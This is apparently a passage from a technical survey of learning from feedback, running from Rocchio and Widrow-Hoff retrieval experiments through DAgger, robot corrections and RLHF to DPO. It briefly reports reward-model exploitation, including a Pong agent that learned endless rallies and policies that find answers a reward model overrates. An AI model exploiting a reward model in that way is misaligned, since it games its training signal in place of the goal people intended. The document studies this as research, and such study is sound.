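The categorization tests used 209,783 Associated Press news stories in 20 categories and 233,445 medical records in 77 categories of heart disease. The researchers trained on the earlier years and tested on the last one. Widrow-Hoff and EG made one pass through the training documents. Document order affects both rules, so the researchers repeated every categorization experiment with ten randomly chosen and ordered training sets and averaged the results.

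The routing experiments used 100 standing queries from TREC, in two sets of 50, which the researchers expanded with either 50 or 1,000 extra words. Here Widrow-Hoff and EG started from the weights produced by Rocchio's formula, then trained on 100,000 randomly drawn examples. The program checked the weights every 100 examples and kept those that ranked the training documents best.

The table reports F1, which is high only if the program both finds most of the right documents and includes few wrong ones. With $a$ correct inclusions, $b$ wrong inclusions and $c$ omissions, F1 equals $2a/(2a+b+c)$. All the categorization figures are for the full training sets. Rocchio and Widrow-Hoff used term weights like SMART's, usually called tf-idf weights. EG used only the presence or absence of each word, because of a software limitation.

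| Test | Rocchio | Widrow-Hoff | EG |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| News bodies | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Medical abstracts, larger categories | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Medical abstracts, smaller categories | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Routing topics 51–100, 50 added words | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Routing topics 51–100, 1,000 added words | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Routing topics 101–150, 50 added words | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
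| Routing topics 101–150, 1,000 added words | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Widrow-Hoff did better than Rocchio in every row but one. On the bodies of news stories, it scored higher in 16 of the 20 categories. Its lead was much larger when documents were represented only by which words they contained, with a score of 0.65 against Rocchio's 0.33.

Rocchio was most competitive in relatively rare categories. On headlines, it scored 0.79 for stories about Dan Quayle, with 400 training examples, and Widrow-Hoff scored 0.78. For stories about Japan, with 2,901 examples, Rocchio scored 0.50 and Widrow-Hoff scored 0.76. This is likely because large categories contain several kinds of story, as in the editor's example, and give an error-driven rule more examples to learn from.

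The exception is routing topics 101–150 with 50 added words, where Rocchio did better than Widrow-Hoff on 37 of the 50 topics. Lewis and colleagues write that "we do not have a good explanation" for this result, which is odd because Widrow-Hoff had started from Rocchio's weights. Papka and colleagues, who analysed the same routing experiments further, report that the extra training did improve results on the training documents, so overfitting might explain the worse results on new ones. But 1,000 added words should make overfitting easier, and there Widrow-Hoff did better, by 0.13 to 0.07.

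EG was the best method in all four routing tests. Papka and colleagues measured R-precision, the share of relevant documents among the top $r$ results, where $r$ is the total number of relevant documents. Increasing the number of added words from 50 to 1,000 reduced Rocchio's score from 33.4 to 19.7, but EG's only from 40.3 to 35.0. This fits the theory, since most of the added words were irrelevant and EG pushes the weights of such words towards zero.

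Lewis and colleagues also list results that Buckley, Salton and Allan had obtained with Rocchio's formula on topics 51–100. The R-precision of these earlier results was 0.383 with 50 added words and 0.407 with 500. In the new experiments, Rocchio scored 0.326, Widrow-Hoff 0.361 and EG 0.415. Lewis and colleagues think the earlier Rocchio scores were higher because the systems adjusted for document length differently. Since a better implementation of Rocchio's formula scored higher than Widrow-Hoff and nearly as high as EG, the categorization results are better evidence for error-driven training than the routing results are.

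### Gradient steps during a search

Dense retrieval made it easy to run gradient descent on the embedding of a single query. *Optimizing Test-Time Query Representations for Dense Retrieval* (Sung, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced TOUR, which does this while the user waits. The relevance feedback comes from a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and a passage together and estimates how relevant the passage is. TOUR changes the query vector to bring the retriever's scores closer to the reranker's, searches again, and repeats this up to three times. The weights of the retriever and reranker stay fixed.

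In one version, the program converts each model's scores for the top $k$ passages into shares that add up to 1. If $p_i$ is the reranker's share for passage $c_i$ and $s_i$ is the retriever's, the gradient step is

$$q_{\text{new}}=q+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i-s_i)\,c_i.$$

This is a difference of two weighted averages, much like Rocchio's, but its size depends on how much the retriever and reranker disagree, so the query stops changing once they agree. Suppose the retriever gives 0.8 to a page about cars and 0.2 to one about cats, and the reranker gives the reverse. The step then adds $0.6\eta$ times the cat page's vector to the query and subtracts the same multiple of the car page's vector.

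Sung and colleagues call their method a generalisation of Rocchio's algorithm, and they prove this for a second version, which divides the passages into positive and negative ones. Its update equals Rocchio's if the positives are the top $k'$ results and the retriever gives all $k$ passages the same probability. Rocchio's weights are then $\beta=\gamma=\eta(k-k')/k$, or $0.7\eta$ for three positives out of ten. A retriever that has just ranked the passages will rarely give them equal probabilities, so in practice the two updates differ from the first step.

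TOUR did much better than Rocchio's formula on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions. The retriever alone gave the exact answer to 41.6% of them. Adding Rocchio's update left this unchanged, while TOUR raised it to 48.6%. But most of the gain came from the reranker, which reached 47.0% just by reordering the same ten results. The reranker took 0.24 seconds per question, compared with 0.44 for TOUR and 0.09 for Rocchio.

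Sung and colleagues also tested the labels and the gradient step separately. On the development questions, the full method scored 48.4%. Taking the top three results as positives, instead of those the reranker chose, lowered the score to 46.1%. Replacing the gradient step with simple interpolation, which moves the query part of the way towards the positives, lowered it only to 48.2%. In this system, which passages were used as positives mattered far more than whether a gradient was used to update the query.

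*ReFIT* (Gangi Reddy, Dasigi and colleagues, 2023) reduced the computation by searching only twice. It scores 100 passages with the reranker once, makes 100 small gradient updates to the query vector, and then searches again. The updates take 30 milliseconds and the second search takes 40, which adds 4.4% to the total time on an ordinary processor and 17.5% when a graphics processor does the reranking. *ReFIT* compares the method to pseudo-relevance feedback but doesn't derive Rocchio's formula from it. Still, each gradient is a weighted sum of the 100 passage vectors, so the 100 updates together add one such sum to the query vector.

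On the BEIR benchmark, the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top 100 rose from 66.8% to 69.2%. Using the extra time to rerank 25 more passages instead raised it to 67.6%. Even a perfect reranker couldn't have exceeded 68.9%, because the other relevant passages were not among the 125. The second search can find passages that the first missed, and it improved 24% of the searches in which the first had found nothing relevant. The quality of the top ten results hardly changed, however, with nDCG@10 at 51.0 against 50.7 for reranking alone.

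With a squared error, the program can find the minimum directly instead of taking gradient descent steps. *Directional Posterior Feedback Fusion for Query Reformulation in Dense Retrieval* uses essentially the Widrow-Hoff loss, plus a penalty on large changes, and finds the minimum by solving one set of linear equations. The solution is a single vector to add to the query, the same one gradient descent would reach after many steps. Computing it requires the overlaps between passages as well as their average.

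The paper also proves that averaging under the same penalty always changes the query less than the squared-error solution does, unless all the passages change it along the same line. For example, if ten equally trusted passages each suggest a change at right angles to the others, and the penalty counts as much as one passage, averaging keeps one eleventh of each suggested change and the squared-error solution keeps half. Keeping more of each change also keeps more of the mistakes, so the method reduces the trust given to passages that disagree with one another. In this example, that adjustment alone cuts the trust by nearly half.

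All these updates last for one search. *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (Chen and Wu, 2026) instead uses gradient descent to learn one vector from many queries and adds it to later queries. With ten reranker scores per query, a separate vector for each of 15 retrieval tasks raised nDCG@10 by an average of 6.36 points across five embedding models. Using the same scores only to reorder the results raised it by 3.21 points. In a test where 80% of the queries supplied scores, the vectors raised nDCG@10 by 5.57 points on the queries that had supplied none.

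Adding the same vector $v$ to every query gives each document $d$ a bonus proportional to $v\cdot d$. The vector can therefore favour the kind of document that a task usually needs, but it can't adapt to individual queries. Chen and Wu also learned a single vector for all 15 tasks from only one score per hundred queries. This raised the average by 1.23 points but lowered the results of one model, Gemini Embedding 2, by 1.54.

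## Learning from improved answers and corrected actions, from 2009

From about 2009, researchers developed methods that need only an improvement on what the system did, or a sign of approval, rather than the right answer. Every training document in the 1996 experiments was correctly labelled as relevant or not relevant, but people who correct a ranking, a translation or a robot's movement rarely give the right answer and instead fix what bothers them most. Researchers also applied corrections to systems that act over time, where each action changes the situation in which the next one is taken.

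### Something better, not something ideal

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) models learning from improved answers. In each round, a program receives a context $x$, such as a search query, and shows the user an object $y$, such as a ranking. The user returns an object $\bar y$ that is somewhat better. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, the engine can take B, D, A, C as the improved ranking. This is probably not the best possible ranking, but the method only needs an improvement.

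The program describes each pair of context and object by a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ and shows the object with the highest score $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$. After each correction, a rule called the preference perceptron changes the weights:

$$w\leftarrow w+\phi(x,\bar y)-\phi(x,y).$$

This update adds and subtracts vectors as the perceptron does, but uses the user's improved answer in place of the right one. For rankings, Shivaswamy and Joachims add up the vectors of the top pages, dividing the vector at position $i$ by $\log(i+1)$. With logarithms to base 2, the correction above adds 0.37 times B's vector and 0.20 times D's, and subtracts 0.50 times A's and 0.07 times C's. The calculation is much like Rocchio's, but the amounts depend on how far each page moved, and the change affects every later query.

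The rule is also a gradient step with a learning rate of 1. The loss is the amount by which the shown object outscores the user's version, and its gradient is $\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,\bar y)$. This gradient stays the same until the program starts to show a different object, after which repeating the old step would correct a mistake the program no longer makes.

### Why the errors shrink

Suppose the value of an object to the user is $U(x,y)=w_*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where the program doesn't know $w_*$. The regret in a round is the value of the best possible object $y^*$ minus the value of the one shown. Feedback is $\alpha$-informative if the correction closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of this gap:

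$$U(x,\bar y)-U(x,y)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(U(x,y^*)-U(x,y)\big).$$

If the shown ranking is worth 6, the best one 10 and the user's version 7, the correction closes a quarter of the gap.

The proof that average regret falls compares two facts about the weights. The weights start at $w=0$, and in round $t$ the rule adds a vector $\delta_t$, which increases their squared length by $2w_t\cdot\delta_t+\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2$. The product $w_t\cdot\delta_t$ can't be positive, because the program showed the highest-scoring object. If no feature vector is longer than $R$, then $\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2$ is at most $4R^2$, so after $T$ rounds the weights have length at most $2R\sqrt T$.

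On the other hand, $w_*\cdot w$ grows in each round by $w_*\cdot\delta_t$, which is exactly how much the user's correction improved the object. The total improvement therefore equals $w_*\cdot w$, and this can't exceed the product of the two lengths, $2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt T$. Since each correction closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, dividing by $\alpha$ and by $T$ gives

$$\text{average regret}\ \le\ \frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt T}.$$

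Quadrupling the number of corrections halves this limit, and Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate than $1/\sqrt T$. The program doesn't need $\alpha$ as an input. If users sometimes make an answer worse, their average shortfall, divided by $\alpha$, adds to the limit, and further rounds don't remove it.

### Clicks, films and delivery routes

To test whether clicks reveal improvements, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students who had each answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the first ranking, then scored both versions using five assessors' judgements. The new ranking was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. Most of the rest were ties because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. Clicking only the top result leaves the ranking unchanged, so a page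 gains nothing from already being first. The clicks were informative even for students who had unknowingly received Google's top ten in reverse order.

The learning tests used simulated users. On a web-search dataset from Yahoo, feedback with $\alpha=0.1$ led to more regret than feedback with $\alpha=1$, but far less than ten times as much, because the simulated users often improved the ranking by more than the minimum. When the feedback came from relevance labels that no linear model could fit exactly, regret levelled off above zero. The preference perceptron still did better over most of the run than a ranking support vector machine, which solves a larger optimisation problem. The researchers retrained the support vector machine whenever the number of examples had grown by 10%, and it took about 20 hours, compared with about 30 minutes for the perceptron. The perceptron also did better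 on film recommendations.

The perceptron rule gives a user's correction the same weight whether it took one change or ten. In *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) multiply the added vector by the number of changes. Their experts improve solutions, such as a salesperson's route through 20 points, by making a series of small swaps, and stop when no swap is worth the effort. Under their assumptions, which include a linear utility, this version puts a fixed limit on the total number of swaps an expert will make, while the limit for the plain perceptron grows with $\sqrt T$.

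In the experiments, the weighted version did best on single routes. With four salespeople, it was the best method when the expert had information that the program lacked but the worst otherwise, perhaps because the first few, heavily corrected routes had too much influence. Goetschalckx and colleagues also tried changing the weights just enough to put the expert's solution ahead by a set margin, much as embedding surgery does with documents. This rule fully corrects every mistake, so it also fits any noise in the corrections, and it brought no significant gain over the perceptron.

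### Errors that compound

A search engine's bad ranking for one query doesn't affect the next query, but a self-driving car's steering error changes the situation it must handle next. If the car drifts towards the edge of the road, its camera shows a view that a good driver rarely sees. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that has learned only from the good driver has no examples of how to get back.

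*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that if a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations its teacher visited, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps of its own, because one mistake can spoil every step after it. For example, a program that copies a 0 or a 1 along a line of 100 positions and miscopies 1% of the time makes one mistake on average if it is always given the correct previous symbol. If it is given its own previous output instead, one slip makes all later symbols wrong until another slip reverses it, and the average rises to about 29 mistakes, according to a formula the paper cites.

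Additional perfect demonstrations don't help much, since they rarely show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method from Ross and colleagues, collects these missing examples.

1. The expert performs the task, and the program records each situation with the expert's action.
2. The program trains a policy to imitate the expert on these records.
3. The policy performs the task. For every situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken.
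4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier records, trains a new policy on the whole collection and goes back to step 3.

At the end, the program keeps the policy that does best in a validation test. The designer can also let the expert take some of the actions in step 3, so that a poor early policy doesn't lead only to situations that a better one would never reach.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to the task's length $T$, DAgger's expected extra loss is at most about $uT\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to $T$. If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee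 is no better than for ordinary imitation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person supplied the steering, at about 1,000 images per lap. A policy trained only on the person's own laps didn't improve with more data. The DAgger policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never did after 15. A test in a Super Mario game involved no human corrections, because the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Under ordinary imitation, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one. DAgger's policies learned to get unstuck and travelled about 3,000 units on stages roughly 4,250 units long.

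The racing policy was a linear model that minimised squared error plus a small penalty, so its final weights were a weighted sum of recorded images. DAgger changed which images went into the sum. An older method, SMILe, added each new policy to a mixture of earlier ones and chose among them at random while driving. After 20 rounds, its car still fell off the track about twice per lap. The mixture continued to use bad policies, which DAgger replaced by retraining on all the records.

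### Approval in place of actions

In TAMER, a framework W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches the system act and signals approval or disapproval. Unlike DAgger's expert, this person doesn't have to know the right action. The program trains a model $\hat H(s,a)$ to predict the signal for action $a$ in situation $s$, then chooses the action with the highest predicted signal. With a linear model and squared error, the training update is the Widrow-Hoff rule with the person's signal as the target.

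Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, has to add up the rewards that may follow an action. TAMER leaves out this sum, on the assumption that the person giving feedback has already considered where the action will lead. It also spreads each feedback signal over the last few actions, since people take a moment to react.

COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats a trainer's approval as a judgement relative to what the learner currently does. A trainer may praise a clumsy attempt in the first minute and ignore the same movement an hour later, when it has become routine, so it makes little sense to treat the feedback as a fixed target for that movement.

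### Taking over only when needed

In DAgger, the expert has to keep giving the right action while the machine does something else. HG-DAgger (2019) lets the expert watch, take the controls when things go wrong and hand them back afterwards. In ThriftyDAgger, the software requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or looks risky, within a limit on the number of requests. *SimPT* (2026) points out that both methods learn only from the expert's actions and make no direct use of whether the robot succeeded on its own.

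Some of the expert's actions are not worth copying either, because people hesitate when they take the controls and often make an abrupt first movement. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, includes a version of HG-DAgger in which several robots share one policy. These robots plan short sequences of actions, called chunks, and the method trains only on chunks in which a person supplied every action. This removes much of the awkward switch between machine and human control from the training data.

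Human time is still the main resource that corrections require. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) replaces the human with coding agents, which write programs that complete the task where the robot failed. These programs produce corrective demonstrations, but the robot's policy may not learn easily from their movements, so the system also has to adapt the demonstrations.

### Pushing a robot arm

A person standing next to a robot arm can correct it with a push. Conventional controllers treat a push as a disturbance and return the arm to the planned path. Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Anca Dragan proposed in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that the arm should use a push as evidence about what the person values.

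The program first bends the planned path $\xi_R$ in the direction of the push, which gives a corrected path $\xi_H$. Each path has a feature vector $\phi(\xi)$, and the program's estimate of the person's values is a weight vector $w$. It looks for new weights $w'$ under which the corrected path scores well against the planned one, with a penalty for moving far from the old estimate:

$$w'\cdot\big(\phi(\xi_H)-\phi(\xi_R)\big)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert w'-w\rVert^2.$$

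The maximum is at

$$w'=w+\eta\,\big(\phi(\xi_H)-\phi(\xi_R)\big),$$

so the estimate moves by a multiple of the feature difference, as in the preference perceptron.

Suppose the arm carries a mug across a desk, and each path has two features, the mug's average height and its average distance from the person, both in decimetres. The planned path has features $(5,4)$. The person pushes the arm down, and the corrected path has features $(3,4)$. With $\eta=0.1$, the weight on height falls by 0.2, and the arm tends to carry the next mug lower from the start.

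Now suppose the person pushes the arm sideways to keep the mug away from a laptop. The program has no feature for the laptop. The push happens to bring the mug closer to the person, from $(5,4)$ to $(5,3)$, so the weight on distance falls by 0.1. Next time the arm will tend to pass closer to the person, whether or not there is a laptop on the desk. More pushes won't solve the problem, because no pair of weights on height and distance can represent "avoid the laptop".

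Two later proposals limit the damage. *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018) changes only one weight per push, which helps when a push aimed at one feature accidentally disturbs another. It can't help if the intended feature is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification* (2020) handles that case by estimating how well any setting of the weights could explain the push. If none explains it well, the robot changes its estimate of the weights very little. This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it still doesn't learn about the laptop until someone adds a feature for it.

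### Corrections as a stream of losses

*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) puts several of these rules into one framework. It converts each correction into a loss $\Delta(s,a)$, which gives a penalty to every available action $a$ in situation $s$. If the person names the right action, that action gets a penalty of 0 and the others get 100. If the person picks one of two actions, actions that resemble the chosen one get a low penalty. If the person says "avoid doors", the loss penalises actions that move closer to doors. If the person does nothing, there is no loss.

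Any online learning algorithm can then reduce the total. For a linear policy, let $\hat a$ be the action with the lowest penalty. The program uses the loss

$$\ell(w)=\max_a\big[\Delta(s,a)+w\cdot\phi(s,a)-w\cdot\phi(s,\hat a)\big],$$

whose gradient step adds a multiple of $\phi(s,\hat a)$ and subtracts the same multiple of the features of whichever action attains the maximum. The steps stop once $\hat a$ outscores every other action by at least that action's penalty. The preference perceptron is a special case, and Schmittle and colleagues describe the update for physical pushes as similar.

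The older proofs are still needed under the common framework. For coactive learning, the general argument gives a bound on total regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds, which is too weak to be useful, so Schmittle and colleagues use Shivaswamy and Joachims' original proof to get a tighter one.

Simulated tests of the method used a small car that followed paths through three houses and chose among 64 short movements at each step. Programmed teachers gave corrections meant to keep it away from doors, stairs or chairs. Teachers consistently needed the fewest corrections when they named the right action. Neither spoken-style rules nor comparisons did better than the other in all three houses. Teachers who let small errors pass gave fewer corrections, but the car then followed the path without avoiding the stairs and chairs.

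### Robots trained on their own failures

Since 2025, the most ambitious work has used vision-language-action models (VLAs), which produce motor commands from camera images and an instruction in words. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence trained with RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human takeovers.

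RECAP trains a second network, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Failed attempts are treated as taking a very large number of steps. An action's advantage is how much better the result was than predicted. If the network predicts 100 more steps, the robot takes 10, and the network then predicts 80, the advantage is $+10$. During training, the VLA receives each action with a short text label that marks its advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is in use, the label is always positive, so the VLA produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

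Amin and colleagues' system gives human corrections a positive label whatever the value function predicts. They call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they don't expect corrections alone to be enough. Taking over from the robot disrupts the task, the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. In their system, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself.

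Training on data from the robot more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate in making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations. For box assembly, each of two training rounds used 600 attempts without help and 360 with takeovers. Output per hour fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second.

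It is unclear how much of this came from the corrections. The T-shirt policy's hourly output rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts without any corrections. In another test without corrections, two rounds of 600 attempts trained the robot out of folding shirts with the collar facing down, and it then succeeded 97% of the time. Both results show that trial and error alone can substantially improve performance on tasks where the robot already succeeds fairly often.

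Trusting corrections automatically is riskier with humanoid robots because they are awkward for people to control. *ROVE* (2026) reports that human takeovers of these robots are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong, and that a policy can learn these faults by copying them. It therefore uses a learned value function to identify what is worth keeping.

Retraining a whole VLA also takes a lot of computation and can damage skills from its earlier training, as *Rho* (2026) notes. RECAP restarts from the original model in each round to prevent drift. Other systems freeze the VLA and train a small network beside it. In *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), this network predicts how a person would change the frozen model's proposed action in the current situation, and the predicted correction is added to that action. A fixed average correction wouldn't work because, if people push a plug left half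 the time and right the other half, the average is zero.

The network also predicts how much people's corrections vary in each direction of movement, and BEE holds the policy close to the human correction only in directions where the corrections agree. Suppose sideways corrections to the plug typically vary by 0.5 mm and vertical ones by 5 mm. BEE then penalizes a 1 mm departure from the predicted correction 100 times as heavily sideways as vertically. Within these limits, reinforcement learning searches for actions that work better than the person's.

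Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other methods that keep the VLA frozen, DSRL and RLT. DSRL uses no human corrections. RLT, from *RL Token* (2026), stores the human's action in place of the model's proposal during training, but when RLT is in use, the proposal always comes from the model. The table gives each method's success rate in per cent, with the same amount of new data for all three.

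| Task | Frozen VLA alone | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0 | 93.3 | 58.3 | 100.0 |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0 | 13.3 | 21.7 | 85.0 |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7 | 31.7 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3 | 30.0 | 76.7 | 90.0 |

RLT and BEE both learned from takeovers, so the gap between them suggests that how a system uses corrections matters as well as whether it gets any. On the charger, RLT's training made a good policy worse, though with about three times as much data it reached 96.7%. BEE also needed less help on the three physical tasks. On the snack packet, for example, it had an intervention rate of 17.0%, compared with 62.1% for RLT. In the simulated task, the two rates were nearly equal.

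## Training language models on human comparisons and examples, from 2017

People can often tell which of two attempts is better even when they couldn't do the task themselves or name the right action. But a system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of practice, which is far too much for people to judge in full. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. The system then learned from the reward model's scores, and people judged less than 1% of what it did. Chatbot developers later adopted much the same method.

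### Turning comparisons into a score

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, from simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to pick the better clip. The reward model gives clip A a score $r(A)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a person prefers A to B:

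$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues with only two options. It predicts that people will choose A over B 73% of the time if A scores 1 point higher, and 95% of the time if A scores 3 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made.

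Suppose the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, $r=w\cdot\phi$. When a person chooses A over B, one gradient step gives

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,(1-p)\,\big(\phi(A)-\phi(B)\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model had given to that choice. The preference perceptron adds the same vector, but always at full strength. Here a choice that the reward model predicted at 95% moves the weights only a tenth as far as one it predicted at 50%.

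When trained on 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well on eight tasks as when trained on the true score. Results on Atari games were uneven, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert the program never learned to beat the first level from human judgements, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro it beat a standard program that had access to the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 comparisons, and less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a goal that is hard to write as a formula.

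The timing of the comparisons mattered. When people made all of them at the beginning of training, the Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and by then nobody was judging the new behaviour. DAgger addresses the same problem with repeated rounds of correction.

### Example answers first, comparisons second

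OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback, and training took three steps.

1. Contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
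2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on these with the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. For 31,000 prompts without human labels, the model wrote its own answers and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changed the weights in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

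Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The reward models generalised to contractors who had not supplied training data, predicting their choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors who had. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which left little room for higher accuracy. Training also had side effects, including lower scores on tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in updates on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on made these declines much smaller. Ouyang and colleagues add that the method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers,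 rather than to human values in general.

Developers still report this order of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning. The reward now combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also received initial supervised training before most of its alignment training. The method can take a lot of data. The same paper reports that, among models with published weights, Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs and Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

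### Staying close to the starting model

A reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those people have compared. If training pushes the score up without limit, the policy may find odd answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that came out of the first step, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy $\pi$ should maximise

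$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence measures how much more likely the policy's answers have become, on a logarithmic scale. If an answer is now ten times as likely as before, its score falls by $2.3\beta$.

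The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Apart from this constant, the ideal result adds each answer's reward divided by $\beta$ to its log-probability. Suppose the email assistant writes a long reply 80% of the time and a short one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the long reply 0 and the short one 1. The share of short replies rises to 40% with $\beta=1$, 65% with $\beta=0.5$, and 97% with $\beta=0.2$.

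This addition applies to the probabilities of whole answers, and a language model has far too many possible answers to list. No simple formula turns the addition into a vector to add to the weights, so PPO approaches the ideal policy gradually, by repeatedly sampling new answers from the current model, scoring them and updating the weights. This is called on-policy training because the model learns from outputs it has just produced.

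### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to reach the same objective without a separate reward model. They solve the equation above for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss for each pair of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

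$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The same loss can take a user's edited draft as $y_w$ and the original as $y_l$. Writing $\hat r$ for the implied reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, one gradient step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

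The first term in the bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred answer, and the second lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front measures how wrong the model's current ranking is. It starts at 0.5 because the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical at first, which makes both implied rewards zero. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred answer's implied reward is higher by 2, and rises to 0.88 when it is lower by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause the language model to degenerate.

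The bracket adds one vector and subtracts another, as Rocchio's formula does. The resemblance is exact for a simple model in which $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(w\cdot\phi(x,y))$. The gradient of each log-probability is then the answer's feature vector minus the average feature vector of all answers. The averages cancel, leaving $\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)$, which is also the preference perceptron's update. This direction is fixed for each pair, so training only determines how much each pair counts, as with the Widrow-Hoff rule.

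In a neural network, both gradients depend on the current weights, so training has to recompute them and the factor in front at every step rather than repeat the first step.

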